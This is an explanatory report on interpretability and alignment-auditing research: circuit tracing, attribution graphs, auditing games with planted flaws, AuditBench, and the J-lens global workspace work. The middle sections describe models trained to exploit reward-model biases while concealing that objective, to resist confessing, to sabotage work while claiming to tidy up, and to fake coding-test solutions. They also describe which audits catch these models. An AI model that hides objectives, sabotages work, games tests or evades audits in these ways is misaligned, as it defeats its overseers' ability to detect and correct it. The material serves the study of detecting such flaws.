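Two teams can also use the same method and find different circuits. In a simple example from *Interpretability in the Wild*, a model runs two identical circuits in parallel and produces the right answer if either one works. Each circuit alone is perfectly faithful, so two teams might publish circuits with no components in common. With ten parallel circuits, any of the 1,023 possible combinations would pass a faithfulness test.

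*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024), which compares methods of finding circuits automatically, notes that many circuits may reach a given level of faithfulness, whereas a circuit that is also complete should be relatively unique, though completeness is hard to test. Checking whether a second team finds the same components is therefore a poor way to replicate a circuit. Low overlap could mean that one team is wrong or that each has found only part of the explanation, and even teams that agree closely could have missed the same backup components.

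When two teams find barely overlapping circuits for the same behaviour, a checker can learn more by ablating each circuit separately and then both together. If the behaviour survives the removal of either circuit but not of both, they are probably parallel routes, and the right explanation includes both. If removing one circuit destroys the behaviour, even though the other can produce it alone, the few components they share are probably essential and the rest matter less than either team thought.

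The same computation can also have more than one circuit explanation because researchers can describe it in different units. One team may use attention heads, another neurons and a third learned features. All three explanations could be faithful to the model and still suggest different repairs. Anthropic's best-known circuits use learned features.

### How Anthropic builds an attribution graph

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduced attribution graphs, the maps of influence between features that Anthropic later used to investigate Claude Opus 4.6. Each graph covers a single prompt. A language model alternates between attention, which moves information between words, and blocks of neurons, which process the information at each word. Instead of tracing the neurons directly, the researchers train a substitute for them, called a cross-layer transcoder, whose features are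 sparse and therefore easier to interpret. Unlike an SAE, which reconstructs a set of activations, the transcoder predicts the neuron blocks' output. Each of its features reads from one layer and can write to all later ones. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's lightweight model at the time, had 30 million features.

Replacing the neurons with the transcoder gives a replacement model, whose errors build up from layer to layer. For each prompt, the researchers therefore add back the difference between the real neurons' output and the transcoder's output as "error nodes". They also fix the attention patterns at their values from the original model. The resulting "local replacement model" gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

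Next, the researchers draw the graph. If a feature *s* has activity *a* and the connection from *s* to a later feature *t* has weight *w*, the arrow from *s* to *t* has strength *a* × *w*. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. A graph can have millions of arrows, so the researchers prune it, which typically removes nine nodes in ten and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. They then group features with related meanings by hand.

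In the standard example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents a graph with a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin and a shortcut directly from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features, the model answered "Sacramento".

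### What the graphs leave out

Error nodes guarantee that the local replacement model matches the original exactly, so the match is not evidence that a graph is right. Without error nodes, the replacement model using the largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were harder than average because the researchers had excluded those on which the original was more than 80% confident. The reported reconstruction error is 21.7% for Haiku and 11.5% for the small model, so Haiku's replacement model may well match Haiku less often.

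Ameisen and colleagues also report a "completeness score", which is roughly the share of the inputs to a graph's important nodes that come from features instead of error nodes. This differs from the completeness defined above. A stricter "replacement score" measures how much of the influence on the answer originates in the words of the prompt instead of in error nodes. One of their example graphs scores 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

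Neither score involves removing anything, so neither can reveal a backup. Attribution graphs are also badly suited to finding backups, because by default they show only features that are active on the prompt. A component like B in the example above, which is idle until A fails, would not appear. The researchers acknowledge that inactive features can matter and suggest looking for those that become active after a single ablation.

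The graphs also don't explain attention. When Haiku picks option B in a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph links the answer to a feature for text that follows "(b)", but doesn't show how the model determined that B was correct. The researchers had to look outside the graph to find features that seem to mark correct answers. In another case, a user disguised a request for malware with scrambled capital letters, and almost all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes. The model refused, but the researchers could not use the graph to trace the refusal to its source. This is a serious limitation for safety work, which often involves unusual prompts.

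Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is a subjective estimate by the people who built the tool, and the prompts weren't chosen at random. It is still candid, since a company that wanted to oversell its method would not have published it. Even in the successful cases, the published findings cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The team found features for planned rhymes in about half of the poems it investigated, and doesn't know whether the model failed to plan in the others or the transcoder missed the plan.

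Interventions on the real model provide the best evidence for the graphs. The graphs' estimates of how strongly one feature influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature on the second. When the researchers made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8), but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers. In the case studies, the researchers followed good practice by fixing their labels and groups of features before measuring the effects. But they typically tried several ranges of layers for an intervention and used the one with the largest effect. Some agreement is also automatic, because their method holds activations fixed up to a chosen layer. The researchers therefore treat changes in the model's actual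 output, such as when it answers "Sacramento", as the most important evidence. An outside checker could fix the layers in advance and see how much of the agreement remains.

### Replications on open models

Outsiders could not run these tests on Haiku, but they could soon build attribution graphs for other models. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced an open-source software library for this on 29 May, two months after the original papers. Participants in Anthropic's fellowship programme led the project with Decode Research, and the website Neuronpedia hosted an interactive version. By November, the developers had tested the library on models with up to 14 billion parameters, according to *Circuit-Tracer* (2025).

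*Collaborating on Circuits, New Graph Features, and a Fellowship Opportunity* (Lin, 2025) announced on 6 August 2025 a joint review of the results, conducted by Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire, EleutherAI and Decode. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues wrote the review, so Anthropic's original researchers were among those judging the replications. The evidence is nevertheless more independent than this suggests, because EleutherAI and Goodfire had each written their own implementation of the method.

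According to the review, these replications reproduced many of the original findings. Gemma-2-2B, a fairly weak model, also linked Dallas to Austin through Texas, and it had direct shortcuts from Dallas to Austin. The method also led to new findings, such as features in Llama-3.2-1B that mark where a clause ends. The model uses them on fragments like "Because the suspect changed the file", which could continue with "he was arrested" or "was discarded". Changing these features changed how the model continued the fragment.

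Other results were less clear. Goodfire studied how GPT-2 completes "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" with a number above 11. Earlier researchers had described a circuit for this. Goodfire's graph contained relevant features but differed somewhat from that circuit, with many features that respond only to a narrow range of years. It also contained a feature that promotes even numbers after odd ones, which does not help the model find a larger number.

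The clearest disagreement is about addition. Other researchers had presented evidence that models represent numbers on a helix and add them using trigonometry, but the graphs show "lookup table" features, such as one for a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The review suggests that transcoders can break up geometric structures, because they are trained to preserve information but not its shape. If so, both accounts may be partly right, and the lookup tables come at least partly from the tool. A second team using the same tool would find the lookup tables again, so it could replicate the finding perfectly but would need a different method to detect the problem.

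The reviewers also tested ways of improving transcoders on GPT-2. One was to train a transcoder further so that the replacement model's predictions came closer to the original's. This reduced the difference between the two sets of predictions from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score also fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705, so the graphs didn't become more complete. The reviewers concede that in many cases there are too many error nodes to trace the important circuits, and that the mechanisms found in small models are often less exciting than Haiku's. A small model may have less to find, so this is only weak evidence against the claims about Haiku.

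### Circuits without a transcoder

In 2026, Arora and colleagues at Transluce and Stanford published a more informative replication. They repeated the city, state and capital study on an open Llama model with 8 billion parameters, tracing the model's own neurons instead of transcoder features. Their results were analogous to Anthropic's. Small sets of neurons handled particular steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changing those neurons changed the answer. Anthropic's transcoder is therefore unlikely to have created the two-step finding.

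Researchers measured faithfulness and completeness on a different task, making verbs agree with their subjects. They chose neurons using 300 pairs of sentences for each of four versions of the task, then tested the resulting circuits on 40 new pairs. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. But the completeness test removes the whole circuit at once, so it could miss a backup route that shares early neurons with the main one. Subject-verb agreement is also a much simpler behaviour than deception or refusal.

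The result seems to conflict with Ameisen and colleagues' finding that transcoders did substantially better than neurons. But they selected neurons by how active they were, whereas Arora and colleagues selected them by their estimated effect on the answer. A very active neuron may have little to do with the task, so both findings could be correct. The comparison gives a company that relies on transcoders a baseline to beat.

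In October 2026, *Sparse Transformer* reported a circuit of 11 neurons in a language model designed as a testbed for interpretability. The circuit's faithfulness was 0.95, but its completeness score was 0.2, where 0 is ideal, so a noticeable part of the behaviour survived the removal of all 11 neurons. Circuits extracted for 14 of 15 further examples also reached a faithfulness of 0.95 with 50 neurons or fewer. A very small circuit can reproduce a behaviour almost perfectly without being its only source, even in a model built to be easy to interpret.

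### Which claims need a complete circuit

Many circuit claims don't require completeness. Lindsey and colleagues present their cases as existence proofs, meaning evidence that a mechanism operates in some context. To support "Haiku sometimes goes through Texas to get to Austin", a checker only needs to change the Texas step and see the answer change as predicted. The shortcut from Dallas to Austin doesn't refute this claim, and neither would showing that the graph is incomplete, since the researchers never said it was complete.

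A circuit explanation needs to be complete when a company uses it to conclude that something is absent, such as when it claims that a repair has removed a behaviour or that a monitor covers every route to it. The company that disabled its model's flattery circuit, for example, should first state which components it disabled, how it ablated them and which prompts the claim covers. A checker would then write new prompts, including unusual ones, and compare the circuit's faithfulness with that of perhaps 200 random circuits of the same size. If ten of the random circuits were as faithful, the published circuit would be much less special than its score suggested.

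Most of the budget should go to looking for groups of components whose removal makes the circuit and the model behave differently from each other. Testing 1,000 groups on 200 prompts takes 400,000 short runs, half on the circuit and half on the model, which is feasible for a small open model. On a company's own model, the checker would need permission to ablate components, but could use restricted queries that return only the model's scores for a few possible answers. The checker should choose each group based on earlier results, as Wang et al. did. A list fixed in advance would be easier to run but would probably miss the largest gaps.

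## Testing whether an interpretability-based audit succeeded

When an auditor finds nothing wrong with a model, the audit report reads the same whether the model is sound or the auditor missed something. Researchers therefore test auditors on model organisms. One group trains a flaw into a model, a second group looks for it without being told what it is, and the first group checks the answer. Much of the later work on auditing builds on a game of this kind that Anthropic ran in 2025.

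### Anthropic's 2025 auditing game

For the planted flaw, Anthropic wanted a model that secretly does whatever it believes reward models score highly, even when this makes its answers worse. Reward models score a language model's answers during training so that it learns to give answers that score well. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes how researchers trained this objective into a version of Claude Haiku 3.5.

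The researchers first trained the model on text that included synthetic documents about an invented research paper. The paper, supposedly from the University of Oxford, lists 52 biases that all reward models share. Some are harmless, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and others are dangerous, such as an aversion to telling users to see a doctor. The researchers then trained the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why. They held out the other five as a test. A model that also acts on those five, which it knows only from the documents, has probably learned the general objective rather than 47 separate habits.

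Four teams investigated the model. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive*, three teams had the model's weights (its parameters) and a sample of its training data. The fourth had only the API, the interface through which customers send prompts and receive text. The three teams with fuller access uncovered the objective, but the fourth failed despite extensive efforts.

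Researchers used SAEs to find features related to the model's objective that were active even on innocuous requests. They also had the model write the user's next message, because Anthropic had trained it to conceal its objective when it answered as the assistant, but not when it wrote as the user. Samuel Marks, one of the game's lead authors, told VentureBeat that the simulated user would sometimes "totally spill the beans". *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate in the original game at only 1.2% of samples. But samples are easy to generate, and at that rate an auditor who takes 200 of them has a 91% chance of seeing at least one leak.

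Searching the training data also worked well. A semantic search finds passages by meaning rather than exact words, so an auditor who notices chocolate in odd recipes may find the invented Oxford paper, which explains the whole pattern, by searching for that. In a later discussion of Google DeepMind's negative results on SAEs, Marks called semantic search a good baseline in the game. He took this mainly as a sign that tasks where interpretability beats other methods are rarer than people had realised.

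The SAE may even have served as a way to search the training data. When Anthropic's researchers had AI agents repeat the audit, the agents could succeed with an SAE trained on the model organism's own training data, but failed with one whose training text left out the invented documents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore worry that SAEs may be a complicated way of retrieving incriminating data. A company auditing its own model has that data, so it could still use the SAE. But this kind of success is weak evidence about whether an SAE would find a flaw that no document describes.

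### How little four teams can show

If the extra access made no difference, and one of the four teams was going to fail anyway through bad luck or lack of skill, there was a one in four chance that it would be the API team. Researchers usually ask for a result that chance would produce at most one time in twenty. The smallest evenly split game that could meet this standard has three teams with the extra access and three without. If three of the six fail, there are 20 possible sets of three, and only one consists of the three teams without access.

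The game is also weak evidence of how often audits succeed. Auditors who find the flaw only 37% of the time would still succeed three times out of three about 5% of the time, so three wins don't rule out a success rate that low. Marks told VentureBeat that Anthropic could currently "probably catch it in all the cases where this happens". That may have been true, but one game with three winners is far too little evidence for it.

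The winning teams had both the weights and the training data, so their success does not show how much each helped. Adding more teams with the same access would not fix this. To separate the two effects, researchers would need four groups of auditors: one with neither, one with only the weights, one with only the data, and one with both. By the usual statistical standards, detecting a rise in the success rate from 50% to 80% between two groups takes just under 40 audits in each, so the whole test would take more than 150.

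People can't do that many audits, because nobody can play the same game again after learning the answer. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* calls recruiting enough experts "near-impossible" and proposes using AI agents instead, since researchers can start any number of them from the same state. The paper's investigator agent, which had chat, data analysis and interpretability tools, solved the 2025 game in 13% of runs and tended to fixate on its early ideas. Running many agents in parallel and pooling their findings raised the rate to 42%.

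Anthropic warns that it used this game both to develop the agent and to test it, so the rates may not hold for other games. Agents also fail in ways that people don't, such as losing track of a long investigation, so a tool that doesn't help an agent might still help a person.

### Separating the tools from the data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used agents to make the comparison that the four teams could not. They were testing the natural language autoencoder (NLA), a new tool made up of two language models. One turns an activation into a short text, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from that text alone. Training rewards the pair for rebuilding activations accurately, in the hope that the text will describe what the activation contains.

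The researchers gave the agents different combinations of NLAs, SAEs and access to the training data. Agents with an NLA could identify the hidden objective without access to the training data, even though the NLA's own training text did not include the invented documents. SAEs trained on similarly generic text did not reliably help in any combination. They had features for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

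This is fairly good evidence that a tool for reading activations can reveal a planted objective without a search. But search alone was also very effective. Agents that could search only the early training text often searched for terms like "reward model" and found the invented documents almost immediately, and the NLA did not help these agents.

The researchers' knowledge of the answer shaped the test. They trained the NLA on a layer just before the middle of the model because earlier work had located a feature for reward-model bias there. NLAs trained on a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models. An auditor looking for an unknown flaw would not know which layer to pick. The researchers also added a clause crediting evidence from the model's internals to an existing grading scheme. They tuned the automatic grader to match their own marks on 22 reports, then froze it. The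 clause is reasonable, but an independent judge should make such decisions.

NLA outputs also contain many false statements about the text the model is processing. An outside checker could run the same procedure on an ordinary Haiku 3.5 and count how often the outputs mention reward-model bias.

### What a sound test needs

Auditors can be good at identifying planted flaws and still report flaws in sound models. In a hypothetical example, 50 of 1,000 models have a serious hidden flaw, and an audit flags 80% of the flawed models and 20% of the sound ones. It flags 40 flawed models and 190 sound ones, so only about 17% of the models it flags are flawed. A test therefore has to include sound models, and the auditors must not know which ones they are.

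In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) ran a game like this at Anthropic. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting test data while claiming to tidy up. They also trained two harmless versions. An auditing agent probed all five, and Samuel Bowman, who does the same job in Anthropic's real pre-release audits, had two hours to sort them using the agent's results. He sorted all five correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model.

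On its own, the agent identified only one of the three saboteurs. It had found incriminating transcripts for the other two, but many milder problems obscured them in its overall summaries and averages. Bowman found those two saboteurs by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

Someone tossing a coin for each model would sort all five correctly one time in 32. But two harmless models are too few to measure false alarms, since an auditor who wrongly flags 78% of harmless models would still clear both about 5% of the time. The saboteurs also did not try to hide, and the audit was mainly behavioural. Interpretability audits could still copy the design, including its use of harmless models as controls. These had also undergone extra training, and they misbehaved more than released Claude models do. Treutlein and colleagues say that the saboteurs would have been trivial to spot if the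 controls had behaved better. If the controls had no extra training, an auditor could do well just by noticing which models had been trained unusually.

A sound test also needs a black-box baseline, in which auditors see only the model's text but get the same time and computing power as auditors with white-box tools, which read or change the model's activations. It should include several types of flaw and report results for each, because an average can hide which ones the auditors miss. For example, a reader on LessWrong objected that Anthropic's automated behavioural audit missed some of the more dangerous planted quirks, including deliberately poor research and faked solutions to coding tests.

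Keeping the answer secret is harder with AI auditors than with people, because the answer may be in a model's training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues chose Claude Sonnet 4.6 as their auditor because it had no knowledge of the paper describing the 2025 game. Later models may well have been trained on that paper, and every public benchmark will have the same problem. A funder could pay for new flaws that stay private until the test is over. For tests on a company's own models, METR's embedded researchers could perhaps hold the answers.

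### An open copy of the audited model

Outsiders could not examine the Haiku model from the game, so Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues built a copy from Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model, using the same invented documents. Several of them had worked on the original. To teach the model to exploit the biases, they trained it on pairs of answers to prefer the one that exploited many biases over the one that exploited few. They then trained it to resist attempts to make it confess.

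The secret was harder to extract from the copy than from the original. Making the copy write the user's message almost never revealed the secret, and neither did asking it to continue a passage about the assistant in the third person, which had worked in 11.4% of samples on the original. Models with the same planted flaw can therefore differ greatly in how easily an auditor can find it.

The researchers also tried a public SAE made by Goodfire, which had not been trained on the invented documents. They ranked its features by activity at the start of the model's answers and examined the top 20. One feature was active on the invented documents and wherever the model exploited a bias, whether by adding needless decimal places or by recommending a film. In the ordinary Llama model, the same feature responds mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so a label based on that model would have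 misled an auditor. The researchers knew what they were looking for and say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team that didn't.

Because the copy is public, anyone can continue the work. For *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, an independent researcher compared 3,573 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair concealing the objective and the other confessing it. Of the SAE's 65,536 features, 43 reportedly differed between the two kinds of answer by more than a strict statistical threshold. The analysis took less than an hour on a rented processor.

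The researcher published the code and some of the numbers, so readers can check them too, and can find mistakes with even a quick look. The threshold is 0.05 / 65,536, or about 7.6 × 10⁻⁷, but one of the five features listed as passing has a *p*-value of 4.5 × 10⁻⁶, about six times the threshold. The text also describes a test for paired data, while the code runs one for unpaired data.

A more serious problem is that the researcher fed the model finished answers, so the features may be responding to wording. One of them is most active on phrases like "As an AI language model". Some of the differences also appeared in the ordinary Llama model, which has no secret to conceal, and one was larger there. The researcher reasonably claims only a correlation. A simple classifier that reads only the words of the answers would help show whether the SAE adds anything.

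### AuditBench

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) extended this work from one flaw to 14, ranging from flattery to a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They planted each flaw in Llama 3.3 70B by two methods, training the model either on documents that describe the flaw or on example conversations that show it. They then trained each model not to confess its flaw, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in total (14 × 2 × 2).

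An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated every model 16 times with each of 13 tool set-ups, for 896 runs per set-up. The agent succeeded in a run if any of its ten final guesses described the planted flaw.

With ordinary chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The three best set-ups were all black-box, with success rates of 58.0%, 53.2% and 51.6%. In each, a helper model wrote many varied prompts, such as document openings for the audited model to continue. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than chat. SAEs gave little benefit on any type of model. Steering the models towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models often produced confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent pursued those instead.

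The average effect of adding one of the five white-box tools to ordinary chat depended on how the researchers had trained the model.

| Method of planting the flaw | Training against confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Weaker | +6.7 points |
| Example conversations | Weaker | Less than 1 point |
| Documents | Stronger | −3.5 points |
| Example conversations | Stronger | −3.8 points |

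Anthropic, where most of the researchers were staff or fellows, concludes that white-box tools can help, but mainly on easier targets. The company deserves credit for publishing a result so unflattering to its own interpretability tools. Government researchers have also run such games, and in one, according to Sheshadri and colleagues, black-box access was not enough to identify models that were hiding their abilities.

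White-box tools performed worse than the best black-box tools on AuditBench, partly because of the agent using them. On a model that fakes solutions to coding tests, the SAE showed features for competitive programming problems, but the agent still asked generic questions about puzzles and code. A more capable auditor than Haiku 4.5, which was a small model even when the study appeared, might have followed up on those features.

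The black-box tools' lead may not carry over to other models either. It was concentrated in models trained on documents, and a model trained on documents about its own flaw will naturally write more of them when asked to continue a text. On models trained on example conversations and given the stronger training against confession, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points. This is the most worrying result for a funder hoping to find a good auditing tool of either kind.

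The best example of an SAE helping is also weaker than it looks. The agent found a model's secret hostility to AI regulation in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with the SAE. But with three other tools, two of them black-box, it succeeded in 14 or 15 runs. The model was also one of 12 on which the researchers had refined their tools. All 12 had the weaker training against confession, so this refinement could partly explain why white-box tools did better on models with that training.

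Ten guesses make the test lenient, especially since an agent might guess flattery or self-promotion without any investigation. Asking the agent for its ten guesses before it examines the model would be a useful control. Every model in AuditBench has a planted flaw, so the benchmark can't measure false alarms.

The 896 runs per set-up also contain less information than 896 independent runs would, because runs on the same flaw tend to end the same way. With chat alone, the agent found the animal-welfare flaw in 60 of 64 runs but the habit of deferring to users in only 17 of 64. If all the runs were independent, the 35.5% success rate would have a standard error of 1.6 points. But for predicting success on a new flaw, the effective sample size is closer to 14, the number of flaws, than to 896. Assuming that success rates vary between flaws with a standard deviation of 35 points, the standard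 error is about nine points. Anyone extending the benchmark should therefore spend money on new flaws rather than on more runs.

### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Companies mostly want to know about flaws that nobody planted. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that their models may be unusually easy to audit, because narrow training changes a small, interpretable part of what a model represents. A flaw that emerges gradually in ordinary training may be more diffuse. The training data in the 2025 game also contained an explanation of the flaw, including an invented Oxford paper that an auditor could find. A model that starts flattering users because flattery scored well in training will have no such explanation in its data, and it may not represent this behavior as a single concept.

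In AuditBench, average success across the tools at finding the same 14 flaws fell from 51.3% on the easiest combination of training methods to 22.2% on the hardest. If detection varies this much between artificial methods, no single rate can be assumed to apply to natural flaws. Natural flaws could also be easier to find than artificial ones, since a model that nobody has trained to deny its flaw might reveal it in ordinary conversation.

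The usual defence of planting flaws is that researchers can't score an audit without knowing the right answer, and planting a flaw is the main way to know it. Anthropic makes this argument in its work on auditing agents, but concedes that planted behaviours may be unrepresentative. The argument is good support for using model organisms to compare tools, but much weaker support for a company that wants to base a claim about a new model on a detection rate. For example, at the 22.2% detection rate from AuditBench's hardest models, a clean audit would lower a 5% risk of a hidden goal only to about 3.9%.

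Occasionally researchers learn the true cause of a natural flaw. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read NLA descriptions of the model's activations, which suggested that it was fixated on the idea that the user's first language was not English. They suspected faulty training examples, and later found some in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response had not. Interpretability provided the lead, and the training examples confirmed it. But the symptom was obvious from the start, so the researchers only had to find its cause, and Anthropic chose which case to publish.

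A company could turn such cases into a proper test by keeping old versions of models whose flaws it later traced, mixing them with repaired versions, and giving them to auditors who know nothing about either. The test would still leave out flaws that nobody found. But if auditors who catch half of planted flaws caught only a tenth of the flaws in this test, the company would have a strong reason to discount its results on model organisms.

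## How outsiders replicated Anthropic's global workspace paper

In July 2026, Anthropic published a new tool for suggesting where auditors should look, together with a much larger claim about how language models think. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that a model keeps a small set of concepts that it can report, control and reason with, while most of its processing runs automatically. They compare this to global workspace theory, which holds that the brain runs many specialised processes in parallel, and that information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a shared space that they can all read. They worked mainly on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and took no position on whether Claude has subjective experiences.

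Anthropic organised some of the scrutiny itself. It invited comments from two neuroscientists, four researchers on AI consciousness, and Neel Nanda of its rival Google DeepMind, and published them as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Nanda received an advance draft, and by the time his review appeared, he had replicated part of the work on an open-weight model with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, whom he mentors through MATS, a research training programme. Neuronpedia hosted an interactive version of the new tool and added ten more open models within days of the launch.

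Nanda (2026), in *A Review of Anthropic’s Global Workspace Paper*, divides the paper into four claims:

- Scientific: a model has a "cognitive space" where it stores some intermediate results while it processes a text.
- Methodological: an older tool, the logit lens, and Anthropic's new Jacobian lens (J-lens) both find this space, and the J-lens finds it better.
- Practical: the J-lens helps with real work such as alignment audits.
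- Philosophical: the cognitive space is analogous to a global workspace.

Nanda accepts the scientific and methodological claims, partly accepts the practical one, and gives no strong opinion on the philosophical one. He already suspected that a cognitive space existed, so he needed less evidence than a sceptic would.

### How the Jacobian lens works

Every layer of a model adds to its list of activations for each token (a word or piece of a word). After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed matrix *W* to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies this final step early, to the activations *h* in some middle layer:

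logit lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*h*))

Here "norm" rescales the activations and "softmax" turns scores into probabilities. The result is roughly what the model would output next if it skipped the remaining layers. The logit lens works well near the end of the model, but earlier layers may represent "spider" in different coordinates from the last layer, in which case it produces gibberish.

The J-lens translates the activations into the last layer's coordinates first. Researchers run a prompt through the model and calculate how a tiny change in each activation at position *t* would change each final-layer activation, at that position and at every later one. If raising one activation by 0.01 raises a final activation by 0.02, the entry for that pair is 2. The full table of entries is a Jacobian matrix. Writing *z* for the final-layer activations, the researchers then average:

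*J* = average of ∂*z*(*t*′) / ∂*h*(*t*) over many prompts, positions *t*, and positions *t*′ ≥ *t*

J-lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* norm(*Jh*))

Each layer has its own *J*. If *J* is the identity matrix, which leaves *h* unchanged, the J-lens becomes the logit lens.

The averaging matters because an activation can have different effects in different prompts. In a question about legs, a "spider" activation may push the model towards "eight". Averaging over a thousand unrelated prompts should mostly cancel out such effects and leave the activation's general tendency to make the model say "spider".

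Including later positions also improves the J-lens. In Nanda's example, a model processing "Michael Jordan" retrieves "basketball" before the text shows whether sport will come up. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the next word but could plausibly appear later. In Anthropic's own tests, a J-lens restricted to a single position scored only slightly better than the logit lens.

*J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, compares the logit lens and the J-lens on a small Gemma model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows words like "been" and "not" in the middle layers, and "spider" appears only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "spiders" appears at layer 21 and ranks first in layers 22 to 24.

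### The evidence from Claude

The J-lens also gives a direction in the activations for each token, which researchers can use to exchange one token for another. They measure how strongly the activations point along each of the two tokens' directions, swap the two values, and leave the rest of the activations unchanged. When Gurnee and colleagues exchanged "spider" for "ant" in Sonnet 4.5, its answer to the question about legs changed from 8 to 6. The method doesn't always work. When they exchanged countries in questions about capitals, languages and so on, the answer changed as intended in 76 of 192 trials, or 101 when they doubled the strength of the exchange.

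They use "J-space" to mean the activations built by adding up a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. It accounts for at most about a tenth of the variation in the activations. To test whether the J-space is special, they split the model's representation of a concept into a part inside it and a part outside it, scaled both to the same size, and tried using each to change which item the model said it was thinking of. The part inside put the new item among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the part outside.

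This is a strong result, although the test somewhat favours the J-space, because the J-lens picks out directions by their effect on what the model says. The evidence about reasoning is more surprising. When the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" while Claude read a Spanish passage, it named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in the passage's language. But when asked to continue the passage, it did so in good Spanish. The replacement therefore affected Claude's deliberate use of the fact that the passage was in Spanish but not its routine use of that fact, as the workspace account predicts.

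### The replication on Qwen

Nanda, Blank and Bhatia used Qwen 3.6 27B, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. They fitted their J-lens on 25 prompts of 128 tokens each, while Anthropic had used a thousand prompts. They skipped the first four tokens of each prompt because their activations were unusually large. They also had to write new test questions to suit a weaker model.

| Test | Result on Qwen | Nanda's comment |
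|---|---|---|
| Multilingual and typo tests | Replicated | The multilingual result held for both reading and intervening |
| Changing what the model reports | Weak but positive effect | None |
| Holding a concept in mind while copying text | Moderate success | None |
| Division of the layers into bands | Similar but less clean | The workspace layers looked like two or three overlapping bands |
| Word association | Low scores | Counts as a success, because the test accepted only one answer per question |
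| Multi-hop recall | Exchanging the answer worked better than exchanging the intermediate step | The questions were probably too easy |
| Poetry and arithmetic | Failed | Possibly experimenter error or a weaker model |

The multi-hop result is more damaging than it looks, because exchanging the answer in Qwen always worked better than exchanging the intermediate step. In the prompt "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the intermediate step is France and the answer is Paris. If the model works in steps, exchanging France for another country early enough should change the answer. But the model might instead combine a general "Frenchness" with the idea of a capital city, without ever representing France as a step. In that case, exchanging France and exchanging Paris should work about equally well. In Claude's workspace layers, unlike in Qwen, exchanging the intermediate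 step worked significantly better, and Nanda uses this to argue against the Frenchness explanation.

He suspects that his questions contained too many pairs like France and Paris, whose directions are closely related. This is plausible, and someone could test it with questions whose intermediate and answer have little in common. Until someone does, the Qwen results don't rule out the simpler explanation.

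Nanda calls four kinds of reasoning test in the Claude evidence especially convincing: multi-hop recall, poetry, arithmetic, and a task in which the model decides whether to repeat or switch a choice. The first three went badly on Qwen, and he doesn't list an attempt at the fourth. His statement that he replicated the "core claims" is therefore somewhat generous. The replication shows that the J-lens can read and change concepts in a model that Anthropic didn't build, but it provides much less support for the claim that the model chains those concepts together.

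The failures are only weak evidence against Anthropic's claims, since these tasks may be too hard for Qwen. Similarly, the tutorial *The Jacobian lens* reports that both lenses scored close to the minimum on poetry in a model with 0.8 billion parameters. A better test would use only sums and couplets that Qwen completes correctly without writing out its reasoning.

### Results on other open models

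An independent developer wrote *JLence*, a new implementation that runs on a laptop. It tests two Qwen and two Gemma models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. The developer reports that five of six findings held, but one of the five is a check that the code works, and another, which the developer calls anecdotal, is a set of answers to questions like "Who are you?"

The best result is about two-step recall. Given a prompt about the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the J-lens ranked "Paris" first by layer 25 of the largest Gemma model, with "France" close behind. The logit lens didn't rank "Paris" first until layer 31. Exchanging France for China also changed all of the model's answers about capital, language, continent and currency.

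The intervention was less precise than it seemed. In the largest Gemma model, swapping France for China also made the model name Beijing as Germany's capital, with a probability of 0.72. The medium-sized Qwen model passed this control, so the problem doesn't simply disappear as models grow. Only the selectivity finding failed outright. When the developer swapped Spanish for French, the models named the language as French but also continued the passage in French.

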